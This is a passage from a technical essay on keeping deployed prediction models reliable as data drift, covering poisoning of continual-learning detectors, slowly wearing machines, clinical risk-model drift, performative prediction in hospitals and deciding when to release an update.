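These changes take few resources. The pair of detectors looks promising because poisoning it takes longer and leaves the opponent more exposed, though the opponent still succeeded. To benefit, a bank or plant would have to notice the campaign while it was under way.

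Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a ready-made defence. According to the 2025 paper on single-task poisoning, researchers had proposed defences for continual learning only against backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data. *Online AutoML* reports that few studies have examined how to secure automated online learning against poisoning. It adapts adversarial training to two kinds of poisoning, false labels and added noise, in a pipeline that also adjusts to drift. This setting is closer to real use than a fixed model, but an opponent who knew of the defence could choose a different kind of poisoning.

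*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives a more general result. It treats poisoning as a game between an opponent with a limited budget, who knows the current model and data, and a learner that uses penalties to limit the damage from each update. It proves that, with an added check from one task to the next, learning still converges if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An opponent who attacked 100 of the first 10,000 updates and 1,000 of the first million would meet this condition, but the guarantee would not cover one who kept poisoning 1% of updates indefinitely.

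## Monitoring machines that wear out

Slow wear can shift what a monitor treats as normal, much as gradual poisoning does, but without an adversary. A bank usually wants its fraud model to follow slow changes in the data, but in maintenance the slow change may be what the monitor should report.

### How a moving baseline absorbs wear

Suppose a monitor takes one vibration reading a day from a pump. It sounds an alarm if the reading exceeds a baseline by more than 0.5 units, and then moves the baseline 5% of the way to the new reading. As the bearing wears, vibration rises by 0.01 units a day. Each day the wear adds 0.01 to the gap between reading and baseline, and the update removes 5% of it. The two effects balance when

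gap = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

so the alarm never sounds. After a year vibration has risen by 3.65 units, more than seven times the alarm limit, and the gap is still 0.2.

With a 1% update, the gap passes 0.5 after about 69 days and would eventually settle at 1.0. But this monitor takes longer to accept harmless changes. The last column of the table assumes the plant starts running a healthy pump faster, which immediately raises vibration by 1 unit.

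| Daily update | First alarm under steady wear | Duration of alarm after a harmless jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 14 days |
| 1% | After 69 days | 69 days |
| None | After 50 days | Until someone resets the baseline |

A monitor that updates more slowly can detect slower wear, but it still misses wear that is slow enough. At an update rate of 1% a day, wear of just under 0.005 units a day never triggers the alarm, although it adds up to about 1.8 units in a year.

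Wear often speeds up, so an alarm that missed the early damage may still sound, though perhaps late. In *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, Le and Nguyen (2026) model bearing damage as growing with the cube of time. Suppose such a bearing fails after 1,000 days, when vibration has risen by 10 units. The alarm sounds around day 370 with a fixed baseline, around day 495 with a 1% update and around day 930 with a 5% update. The 5% update leaves the plant 70 days to order a part and schedule the repair, compared with 630 days for the fixed baseline.

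### Separating wear from other changes

A rise in measured vibration may mean that the machine is worn and needs repair, or that the sensor has drifted and needs recalibration. A new baseline is appropriate only if the rise comes from a change in how the plant runs the machine.

The simplest safeguard is a reference period that later data can't change. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) gives 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up a control chart, which compares new readings with fixed limits. At one reading a day, that takes more than three months, during which the pump in the example would wear by a full unit. Hourly readings shorten the period to about five days, but successive readings then resemble one another, so each adds less information. "Self-starting" charts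 avoid the wait by estimating the normal mean and spread as they run. But if the baseline is a plain average of all readings so far, it absorbs half of any steady wear, and the pump's alarm comes after 100 days instead of 50.

Another safeguard is to update only on readings that look normal, as the water plant detectors did. In the pump example, this makes no difference if "normal" means within the alarm limit, because the gap never exceeds 0.2 and the monitor accepts every reading from the worn bearing. A stricter rule helps. If the 5% monitor stops updating whenever the gap exceeds 0.15, the baseline freezes on day 28 and the alarm sounds on day 63. But readings from a healthy pump must then vary by less than 0.15, because any larger harmless jump freezes the baseline until a person resets it.

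A physical model predicts what each reading should be at the current speed, load and temperature, and the monitor tracks the difference between prediction and reading. A heavier load changes both, so it causes no alarm, whereas wear changes only the reading, unless someone keeps refitting the model to recent data. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, write that physical models are easy to explain and need little historical data. However, these models cost a lot to build for complex machines and may leave out failures nobody expected.

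Comparing physically related measurements can also reveal a faulty sensor, as it helped to reveal false readings in the water plant. When one sensor drifts by itself, its readings lose their usual relation to those of other sensors, whereas wear often affects several signals together. If a part has only one sensor, this comparison isn't possible, and someone has to check the sensor itself.

To handle changes in operation, a plant can keep a separate model for each operating mode. *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity* (Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr, 2023) explains the benefit with a lamp that normally burns either red or blue. A monitor that uses only the average colour treats violet as normal. It has to tolerate both red and blue, so it misses smaller changes. Such a monitor can also miss wear in a pump that vibrates at 1 unit under low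 load and 3 units under high load. The average is 2, so wear that raises the low-load reading to 1.5 makes the pump look more normal.

In simulations, Bette and colleagues found that knowing the normal states made changes in averages, spread and correlations much easier to detect. But their real data came from road traffic, not machines. The simulations also assumed that the system's intended state was known. A plant should determine this state from something that wear doesn't affect, such as a speed setting or a production plan. If the monitor infers the state from vibration, it may classify a worn machine as a healthy one in a new state.

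### When an old operating mode returns

A monitor that keeps only its latest model can raise false alarms when an earlier mode returns. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, tested this on data from a coal pulveriser at the Zhoushan power plant in China. The pulveriser's operating mode changes with the coal type and the plant's load. Their monitor used PCA, the method behind the network traffic detector, to learn how nine measurements vary together.

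Researchers trained a PCA model on one operating mode, retrained it on a second and then tested it on a third that resembled the first. Ordinary PCA had lost what it learned from the first mode, and raised false alarms on 91% of normal readings in one test and 23% in another. A modified version raised none in either test. It detected 98% of the faulty readings after an air leak and 89% after heavy vibration began. It first detected the vibration after seven minutes.

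The modified version limits forgetting, which also affects neural networks, by penalizing changes to parameters that mattered in earlier modes. It needs the old parameters but not the old data. Zhang and colleagues caution that it works only if the modes are similar and is more reliable for recent modes than for older ones. Continual updating alone did not prevent forgetting. In their simulated data, a version of PCA that kept adjusting its parameters flagged practically every normal reading as abnormal when the first mode returned.

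However, the modified monitor could still treat wear as normal. It keeps its earlier estimate of how the measurements vary together, but at the start of each mode it re-estimates their normal level and spread from a few new readings. This assumes the machine is healthy at that point. If a bearing wore during the previous mode, its higher vibration becomes part of the new baseline. The tests couldn't reveal this because each covered only 24 or 36 hours of the third mode, and the fault began partway through. They are useful field evidence on returning modes, but not on wear that builds up over months.

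### How small a fault a monitor can detect

Even with a perfect baseline, a slight fault takes many readings to detect. Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello (2026), in *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio*, study a monitor that chooses between a model of the healthy machine and a model of a faulty one. It adds up evidence from each reading, much as CUSUM does, and picks the model that makes the readings more probable. If the machine is healthy, the chance of picking the wrong model after N readings is about

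Φ(−f × √(vN/8))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets, f is the size of the fault, and v measures how strongly that kind of fault affects the readings. Halving f means that the monitor needs four times as many readings for the same reliability, the same square law as for small rises in a model's error rate.

The kind of fault can matter even more than its size. In a simulated double pendulum that a controller holds upright, v is 1.1 for friction at the first joint and 72.7 for friction at the second. By the formula, a monitor needs about 22,000 readings to distinguish a 10% rise in friction from normal at the first joint with a 5% chance of error, but only 330 at the second. The paper's correction for the similarity of successive readings roughly doubles both numbers. Because the two kinds of friction affect the readings in similar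 ways, a monitor may detect wear before it can identify which joint is worn.

The controller makes detection harder because it keeps the pendulum's average position steady. Friction changes only the size and pattern of the fluctuations, so a baseline that tracked the average position would never detect it. Many industrial machines also have controllers that compensate for disturbances, so their monitors may need to track the spread of the readings or the controller's effort.

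Penacho Riveiros and colleagues also found that the best predictor may be a poor fault detector. In a second simulated system, a filter predicted each reading from earlier ones, and the monitor checked the prediction errors for signs of added friction. The monitor detected friction poorly with the Kalman filter, which has the smallest errors when the system is healthy. It did much better with a filter tuned for detection, although that filter's average squared error was twice as large. Neither filter adapts to wear as a moving baseline does, so this doesn't test the pump example directly. But it shows that an operator who chooses a monitor only by its prediction error may choose one that detects faults poorly. The results come from simulations of simple linear systems whose faults the researchers had specified in advance.

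### Predicting remaining life

Some maintenance models estimate a machine's remaining useful life, which is how long it is likely to run before it needs repair or replacement. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) describes one approach that estimates this time directly from an index of damage, and another that forecasts future sensor readings and checks whether they will cross a failure threshold. A less common type of model gives the probability that the machine will run without failure for a set period, such as the next month.

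If a machine fails on day T, the correct prediction of its remaining life on day t is T − t days. These labels all become known at once, when the machine fails. A bearing that runs for 1,000 days therefore yields 1,000 labelled daily readings but only one example of a failure. For this reason, Le and Nguyen count each complete history, from first use to failure, as a single training case.

Complete run-to-failure histories are scarce because companies usually repair equipment before it fails badly. Hamilton and Ali note that researchers therefore rely heavily on public datasets, such as NASA's turbofan engine wear data and the FEMTO bearing data. Jamshidi and colleagues write that running machines to failure is mainly suitable for non-critical equipment, so companies' complete histories tend to come from the machines whose failures matter least.

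A good maintenance model makes the shortage of failure data worse, because its warnings lead crews to replace parts before they fail. This is another case of the selective labels problem, though the record still shows that each part lasted at least until its replacement.

Mistaking replacements for failures can bias each new model further. Suppose a model correctly predicts that bearings last 1,000 days, and the crew always replaces them at 80% of the predicted life. If the records count each replacement as a failure, the next three models will predict lives of 800, 640 and 512 days. The plant would discard more and more good bearings while the model appeared accurate.

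### How many failure histories a model needs

Le and Nguyen propose a formula for the number of complete histories needed to reach a given accuracy:

n = 0.016 × B² × p / e²

Here B is the longest remaining life that the model may predict, p is the model's complexity, and e is the target error. Halving the target error quadruples the number of histories needed. Using known physics reduces p, because the model then has to learn only a few parameters of the wear curve and a simple correction.

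| Data | Target error | Histories available | Needed by a neural network | Needed with known physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbofan engines | 20 cycles | 100 | 198 | 14 |
| Bearings on a test rig | 3,000 seconds | 6 | 143 | 5 |
| Laboratory batteries | 73 cycles | 124 | 7,627 | 286 |

Le and Nguyen set the constant in the formula by assuming that this network needs 200 histories for an error of 20 cycles, so the figure of 198 for engines is not an independent prediction. But a published network trained on 100 engines had already reached an error of 16.2. For bearings and batteries, the target errors are roughly what published models had achieved with the histories available. The formula's estimates are therefore about 24 times the number of bearings and 60 times the number of batteries that those models used, though some of the models relied on features chosen with engineering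 knowledge. The numbers are better treated as cautious upper estimates than as minimum requirements.

The comparison between the last two columns is more useful because it depends only on the complexity of the models. However, the model's damage curve has to be roughly right. If bearing damage grows with the cube of time and the model uses a straight line, an error of about 4,300 seconds, or 28% of the average bearing's life, remains however many histories the model is trained on. A flexible exponential curve is also wrong, but its remaining error is only about 500 seconds.

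The paper also estimates how much information a bearing's history provides if maintenance cuts it short. Under the cube law, most of the information comes near the end of the bearing's life, when damage grows fastest. The table shows how many interrupted histories would be as informative as one complete history.

| Share of life observed | To estimate current damage | To predict the time of failure |
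|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 32 | 128 |

These ratios assume that every history stops at the same fraction of the machine's life. In practice, crews don't know that fraction, and they tend to replace the parts that look worst, so the surviving records are not a random sample of wear.

Batteries appear different because they degrade fastest early on. By the formula for current damage, a battery history that stops halfway has 99% of the value of a complete one. Published battery tests contradict that figure when the goal is to predict failure. Predictions improved by a factor of about 1.7 between 12% and 50% of a battery's life, while the formula implied 1.06. Le and Nguyen acknowledge that knowing a battery's present condition isn't enough to tell how it will behave near the end of its life. Yet their study-planning example counts 200 half-finished histories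 as 198 complete ones, which is probably far too generous.

The test-rig data also omit much of what makes updating difficult. The six bearings lasted between 1.7 and 7.3 hours, too short a time to include a change of season, a replacement sensor or a new production schedule. The formula also depends on future machines resembling past ones. A plant with five bearing failures a year would need 29 years to collect 143 complete histories, and by then the oldest might come from equipment it no longer used.

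## Patient monitoring and outcomes changed by the model

Treating a patient promptly can prevent the outcome that a model predicted, which makes the warning look like a false alarm in the records. Hospital data also drift for many reasons unrelated to the model, and the usual response is to refit the model to recent outcomes. Refitting can do harm if the model influenced those outcomes.

### Changes in patients, care and records

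EuroSCORE, a model from 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that surgical results improved so fast that the model soon became outdated, but that its replacement did not appear until 2012. Clinical researchers call a growing gap between predicted and observed risks calibration drift.

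If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a standard model fitted to those data matches the middle of the period, so it is already two and a half years out of date when its developers finish it. Changes in how staff measure an input can also make the predicted risks less accurate, and Jenkins and colleagues cite research with nine real examples of this.

Records can also change while patients and care stay the same. American hospitals replaced ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, with ICD-10, which has about 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied the effect in records of over 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested each model on every year. Both the data and the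 models' performance fell into two groups, before and after the new codes. The change coincided with worse predictions, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories to soften its effect. However, because the dates were anonymized, they could place an admission only to within about a year, so other changes at the hospital around that time could have contributed.

### Rarer outcomes and more false alarms

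The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which of its patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices treat the tenth of patients with the highest estimated risk as high risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. They applied the original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to each December's patients and checked what happened to them by the following March.

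| Date of score | Patients hospitalized or dead within 90 days | High-risk patients with that outcome | Share of all such outcomes in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

By the end, the score was producing about 18,300 more false alarms than at the start. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change.

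Nearly all of the decline follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The score always marks a tenth of patients as high risk, and that tenth always contained about half of those who went on to be hospitalized or die. Even if that share had been the same in 2020 as in 2016, the proportion of correct warnings would have fallen to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs whose distributions had shifted, mostly related to clinic visits, hospital stays and laboratory tests. The rarer outcome helps to explain why refitting the model without those inputs did not reduce the drift. Recalibration (adjusting the estimated risks to match recent outcomes) wouldn't change which patients are in the top tenth, because it keeps them in the same order.

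Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores and measured the pandemic's effect from the 2019 scores to the 2020 scores. But the largest drop came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals, so something else probably contributed to that drop.

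The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the veterans who had a visit, the proportion who were neither hospitalized nor dead within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The study counts all those who avoided both outcomes as false alarms, although the visit may have kept some of them out of hospital.

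Kolla and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 24 US hospitals and report that a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time. They suggest that the model may have become less reliable because patients were more severely ill and more of them died. More alerts may be appropriate if more patients are in danger, so a hospital also needs to know what share of the alerts was correct.

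### Repairing a model as the data shift

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hospitals could find harmful shifts without waiting for labels and then repair the model. The researchers used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards in seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network used 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018, tested it on later patients, and looked for shifts by comparing its outputs between groups of patients.

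The test detected differences between age groups, between nursing home patients and others, and between types of hospital. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to look for blood clots). The researchers found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

Subasri and colleagues measured the decline in performance with the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The changes in blood testing lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The test detected no shift when the researchers treated the months of the COVID-19 pandemic as one group, but it did detect one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows.

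The researchers then simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the latest 60 days of data, a period the researchers chose partly to allow for late labels. Longer training made the network lose older patterns and overfit the new data.

The reported gain over a model that was never updated, an AUROC difference of 0.44 during the pandemic, is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the old model could have scored at most 0.56, yet the paper gives scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of patients. Subasri and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which makes the finding that updates helped more credible than the size of the benefit. The simulation also used old records, in which no treatment had depended on the model's predictions, so it can't show what retraining does once doctors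 respond to the model.

### Calibration and ranking after launch

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months while clinicians in one large healthcare organization used them. Each model made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models during that time.

The study tracked ranking, measured by the AUROC, and calibration. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, while a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

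| Model | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk based on scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

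The calibration of the deterioration and sepsis models worsened within six months, while their ranking of patients hardly changed. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the worse calibration late. Staff often act when a predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, and poor calibration changes how many patients pass it.

Calibration worsened as more inputs were missing when the model made a prediction, for example when a nurse had not yet entered vital signs or a laboratory result was pending. Changes in patient demographics had a much weaker association with calibration. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days and confirmed diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks. The study covers only four models in one organization, and missing inputs and calibration may be associated only because both changed steadily after launch.

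The models' success could also have lowered their calibration. If a warning leads to early treatment that works, fewer high-risk patients have the outcome. The high predictions then look too high, the calibration slope falls, and the ranking of patients by risk gets worse. Kopanitsa raises this possibility in general terms. The two models whose calibration fell most were also the two designed to prompt ward staff to act. But the study's only measure of how staff responded, the rate at which they acknowledged or overrode alerts, had little association with calibration. Kopanitsa did not study the effect on patients' health, so the results can't show whether calibration fell because the models were failing or because they were helping patients.

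### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem into mathematical form. Ordinary learning theory assumes that cases come from a distribution the model doesn't affect. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then fits the next model to data that the last one helped to produce:

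θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance that probability has to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
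- The strong convexity, γ, is the least that the loss curve bends upwards at any point. With a high γ, one model is clearly best, and small changes in the data don't move that best model far.
- The smoothness constant, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. A low β means a smoother loss.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

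ε < γ/β

If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest points of the two loss curves can be at most βεd/γ apart. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking.

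A simple hospital example shows both sides of the bound. Take a group of similar patients who each have a 30% risk of sepsis without treatment. Staff treat them more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that

actual risk = 30% − k × predicted risk

with zero as the minimum. Here k combines how strongly staff respond with how well the treatment works. If the prediction changes by one percentage point, the actual risk changes by k points, so the sensitivity is k. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, which puts the bound at 1. The first version of the model comes from untreated patients and correctly predicts 30%.

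| Version | Predicted risk, k = 0.5 | Actual risk | Predicted risk, k = 1.2 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.75% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 20.6% | 0% | 30% |
| Later versions | approach 20% | approaches 20% | keep alternating | keeps alternating |

With k = 0.5, every retraining halves the distance to 20%. With k = 1.2, the first version prompts enough treatment to prevent every case. The second version is trained on those results and predicts no risk, so staff stop treating patients and sepsis returns.

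### Beyond the bound

Retraining can fail to converge if the sensitivity ε reaches γ/β. It can also fail at low sensitivity if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, or if it isn't smooth. In the example with k = 1.2, a stable prediction exists at 13.6%, but retraining never reaches it because each round multiplies any distance from 13.6% by 1.2 until the predictions swing between 0% and 30%.

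With a treatment threshold, there may be no stable prediction, meaning one that matches the outcome it produces. If staff treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% is treated, and treatment halves the actual risk to 15%. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 15%, treatment stops, and the risk returns to 30%. The same happens for any threshold between 15% and 30%. Hospitals often act on thresholds, so this failure is more relevant to them than the smooth example suggests.

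Keeping older data can dampen the swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the convergence speed found by Perdomo and colleagues is the best that can be guaranteed when retraining on the latest data alone. It also shows that, under a related condition that measures sensitivity differently, averaging the two latest datasets raises the bound from 1 to about 1.155. Simple cases can do better than this. In the hospital example with k = 1.2, training on the two latest rounds gives predictions of 30%, 0%, 15%, 21% and 8.4%, which then gradually settle at 13.6%.

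*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the limit on sensitivity and the need for strong convexity. People may respond to the model in any way, including by using thresholds. The result applies to every deterministic learning algorithm whose average static regret shrinks towards zero, such as online gradient descent with convex losses. Regret guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the current model, so they also hold if doctors and patients react to it.

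The proof compares the algorithm with any fixed model. Part of the difference in loss is the ordinary regret, which shrinks by assumption. The rest is the difference between the loss on the cases that occurred and the average loss under each model's distribution. Each case comes from the distribution of the model in use at the time, so these differences average out to zero.

However, the guarantee applies to a random mixture of all T models produced so far. For each new patient, the hospital would draw one of these models at random and use its prediction. On the data this generates, no single fixed model would outperform the mixture by more than the regret divided by T. Two identical patients could therefore get different predictions and different care, which a hospital would have trouble defending.

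The theorem also doesn't help a model that keeps alternating between 30% and 0%. A random choice between those two versions would lead to sepsis in 15% of patients, and a constant prediction of 15% would fit these data better than the mixture. Retraining on all past rounds keeps regret low, but retraining on only the latest round does not. In the example, retraining on all past rounds gives predictions of 30%, 0%, 15%, 14% and 13.8%. The drawback, familiar from window theory, is that a model that gives equal weight to its whole history adapts slowly to ordinary drift.

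### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

A stable prediction can still lead to worse outcomes for patients. With k = 0.5, the stable prediction of 20% understates the untreated risk by a third, so staff treat less than they would if they knew that risk, and 20% of patients get sepsis. If the hospital had never retrained the first version, only 15% would have. Retraining causes five extra cases per 100 patients, assuming that the more intensive treatment has no serious side effects.

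The first version looks badly calibrated because it predicts a 30% risk, while the actual risk when it is in use is 15%. The stable version predicts 20%, which is exactly the risk when that version is in use. Jenkins and colleagues summarize an argument by Lenert and others that models in use affect their own data and later performance, and can become hazardous without surveillance. They propose prequential testing as a possible solution and call for more research. But the stable version would score better on prequential testing here even though the first version protected more patients, so surveillance has to measure more than predictive accuracy.

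Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. In the hospital example, this model predicts a 27.5% risk of sepsis, and 16.25% of patients get it. Its squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.149 against 0.160) because a rarer outcome is easier to predict. This definition is closer to what a hospital wants, but it still favors models that make outcomes predictable over models that keep patients healthy.

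The difference becomes dangerous when a prediction is self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because its model predicts default, which makes default more likely. A forecast of death can do the same in intensive care. Imagine patients who have a 40% risk of dying with full treatment, and a team that withdraws more care as the forecast rises, so that

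actual risk = 40% + 0.5 × predicted risk

The first version predicts 40%, and 60% of the patients die. Retraining raises the prediction to 60%, then 70%, then 75%, and it settles at 80%. The sensitivity is 0.5, well within the bound, and each new version seems to correct an underestimate in the last. But the death rate ends up twice as high as under full treatment. The performatively optimal model is even worse for patients. It predicts certain death for everyone and 90% of them die, but its squared error is only 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model.

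These numbers are invented, and real hospitals may not behave this way. The harm depends on how strongly staff respond to predictions and how that response affects patients. Kolla and colleagues, Subasri and colleagues, and Kopanitsa measured neither, so their studies don't show how strong the loop is in practice.

### Recording treatment

If a model predicts a 30% risk of sepsis and only 15% of patients get it, the hospital can't distinguish between at least two explanations using predictions and outcomes alone. The untreated risk may still be 30%, with the warnings leading to treatment that halves it, in which case the hospital should keep the model's estimates. Alternatively, the risk may have fallen to 15% for an unrelated reason, such as a change in which patients the hospital admits, while the warnings achieve nothing. The hospital should then lower the estimates.

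The hospital therefore needs to record which treatment each patient received, when they received it, and whether staff had seen the prediction first. But adding treatment to the model as an input isn't enough. In the table, treatment halves every patient's risk, and doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients.

| Patients | Treated | Sepsis among treated | Untreated | Sepsis among untreated |
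|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe cases | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| 500 mild cases | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 105 (21%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Overall, treated patients get sepsis more often than untreated ones, so a model without data on how ill they are would make treatment look harmful. Comparing patients of equal severity corrects this. The hospital therefore also has to record the facts that led doctors to treat, but some of these, such as how a patient looked at the bedside, may never be entered in the database.

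### Estimating untreated risk

With good records, the hospital can train a model to predict what would happen without treatment, for example by using the inverse-propensity weighting that banks can use for audited payments. In the table, one in five severe cases went untreated, so each untreated severe case counts five times. Four in five mild cases went untreated, so each of those counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of sepsis cases is 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 out of 1,000, which recovers the untreated risk of 30%. A model fitted this way would keep predicting 30% after each retraining, because successful treatment no longer lowers its estimate. It could also follow ordinary drift, since new untreated patients would reveal a change in risk.

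The method becomes unreliable if staff treat nearly everyone who looks ill. If they treated 99% of the severe cases, five untreated patients would have to represent all 500. With two cases of sepsis among those five, the estimated risk would be 40%, and with three it would be 60%. If staff treated all 500, there would be no data on their untreated risk. The problem gets worse when staff trust the model, because they leave fewer patients with high predicted risk untreated. The estimate is also wrong if doctors relied on facts missing from the records, and more data would not correct that error.

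Untreated risk isn't always the right thing to predict. A team deciding whether to withdraw intensive care needs to know the chance of survival if full treatment continues. When a treatment is scarce, it is most useful to predict how much it would reduce each patient's risk. A patient whose 60% risk can't be reduced gains less from it than one whose 20% risk would disappear. Estimating that reduction requires reliable data on both treated and untreated patients.

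An easier option is to keep using a model fitted to data from before its launch, when it could not have affected treatment. This prevents the feedback loop, but the model can become inaccurate as other conditions change, as happened with EuroSCORE. The usual clinical compromise is to recalibrate the old estimates to recent outcomes, but this brings the loop back unless the recalibration accounts for treatment.

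### Randomized comparison groups

The most reliable way to measure the model's effect is to hide its predictions for a random sample of patients. Doctors still examine and treat these patients as they see fit, so the comparison is between care with and without the model. Because the sample is random, the two groups are otherwise alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If 30% of the patients with hidden predictions get sepsis and only 15% of the others do, the warnings work. If 15% of both groups get sepsis, the risk has fallen for some other reason.

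The group whose predictions are hidden from staff shows the risk under ordinary care, which is lower than the untreated risk if doctors recognize some cases on their own. The risk under ordinary care is often more useful to know, because it is the risk patients would face if the hospital switched the model off. If the same staff care for both groups, they can make the comparison less reliable by applying what they learn from the warnings to patients whose predictions are hidden. Assigning whole wards at random reduces this problem, but the experiment then needs more patients because those on the same ward tend to resemble one another.

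A hospital can detect large effects quickly. With 120 patients in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in risk from 30% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. If the model lowered the risk only from 30% to 27%, the hospital would need about 3,500 patients in each group for the same chance. The experiment takes even longer if outcomes are rarer or take months to appear, and conditions may change before it ends.

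Hiding a useful warning is ethically difficult because it can hurt someone. With k = 0.5, hiding the first version's predictions for 100 patients would lead to about 15 more cases of sepsis. Ethics committees waived the need for consent in the studies by Kolla and colleagues, Subasri and colleagues, and Kopanitsa, largely because the researchers only analysed existing records. That reasoning doesn't extend to an experiment that changes what doctors know about their patients.

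Randomly hiding a model's warnings for some patients is easiest to justify before general launch, while no one knows whether the warnings help. A hospital that can't introduce the model on every ward at once could choose the order at random, which delays the benefit for some patients but takes nothing away from existing care. Once good evidence shows that the warnings save lives, permanently hiding them from one group's clinicians is much harder to defend, even though drift means the evidence will become outdated. The hospital could then randomize only patients near the treatment threshold, for whom the right decision is uncertain. This would continue the comparison where an error does the least harm, but it would provide no new data on the patients at highest risk.

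To test a model that predicts death, a hospital could not ethically withdraw treatment at random to see who survives. It could, however, hide an unproven forecast from the care team for randomly chosen patients while everyone continues to receive ordinary care. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, hiding it protects those patients.

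## Deciding when a model may be updated

Retraining a hospital model on recent outcomes can leave patients worse off, and retraining a bank's model on poisoned payment data can make it miss fraud. But a model left alone becomes outdated as conditions change. An operator with a new version ready can therefore err by keeping an outdated model or by releasing a worse one.

The harm from either mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model monthly. The latest version has a 75% chance of stopping 5 more frauds a day than the old one, and a 25% chance of missing 20 more. If the bank keeps the new version for 30 days even if it performs badly, it should expect to miss about 38 more frauds than with the old one. If it can spot a bad version and restore the old one after 10 days, it should expect to stop about 63 more. Whether an update is worth making can therefore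 depend on how quickly the bank can undo it.

### How much deployed models decline

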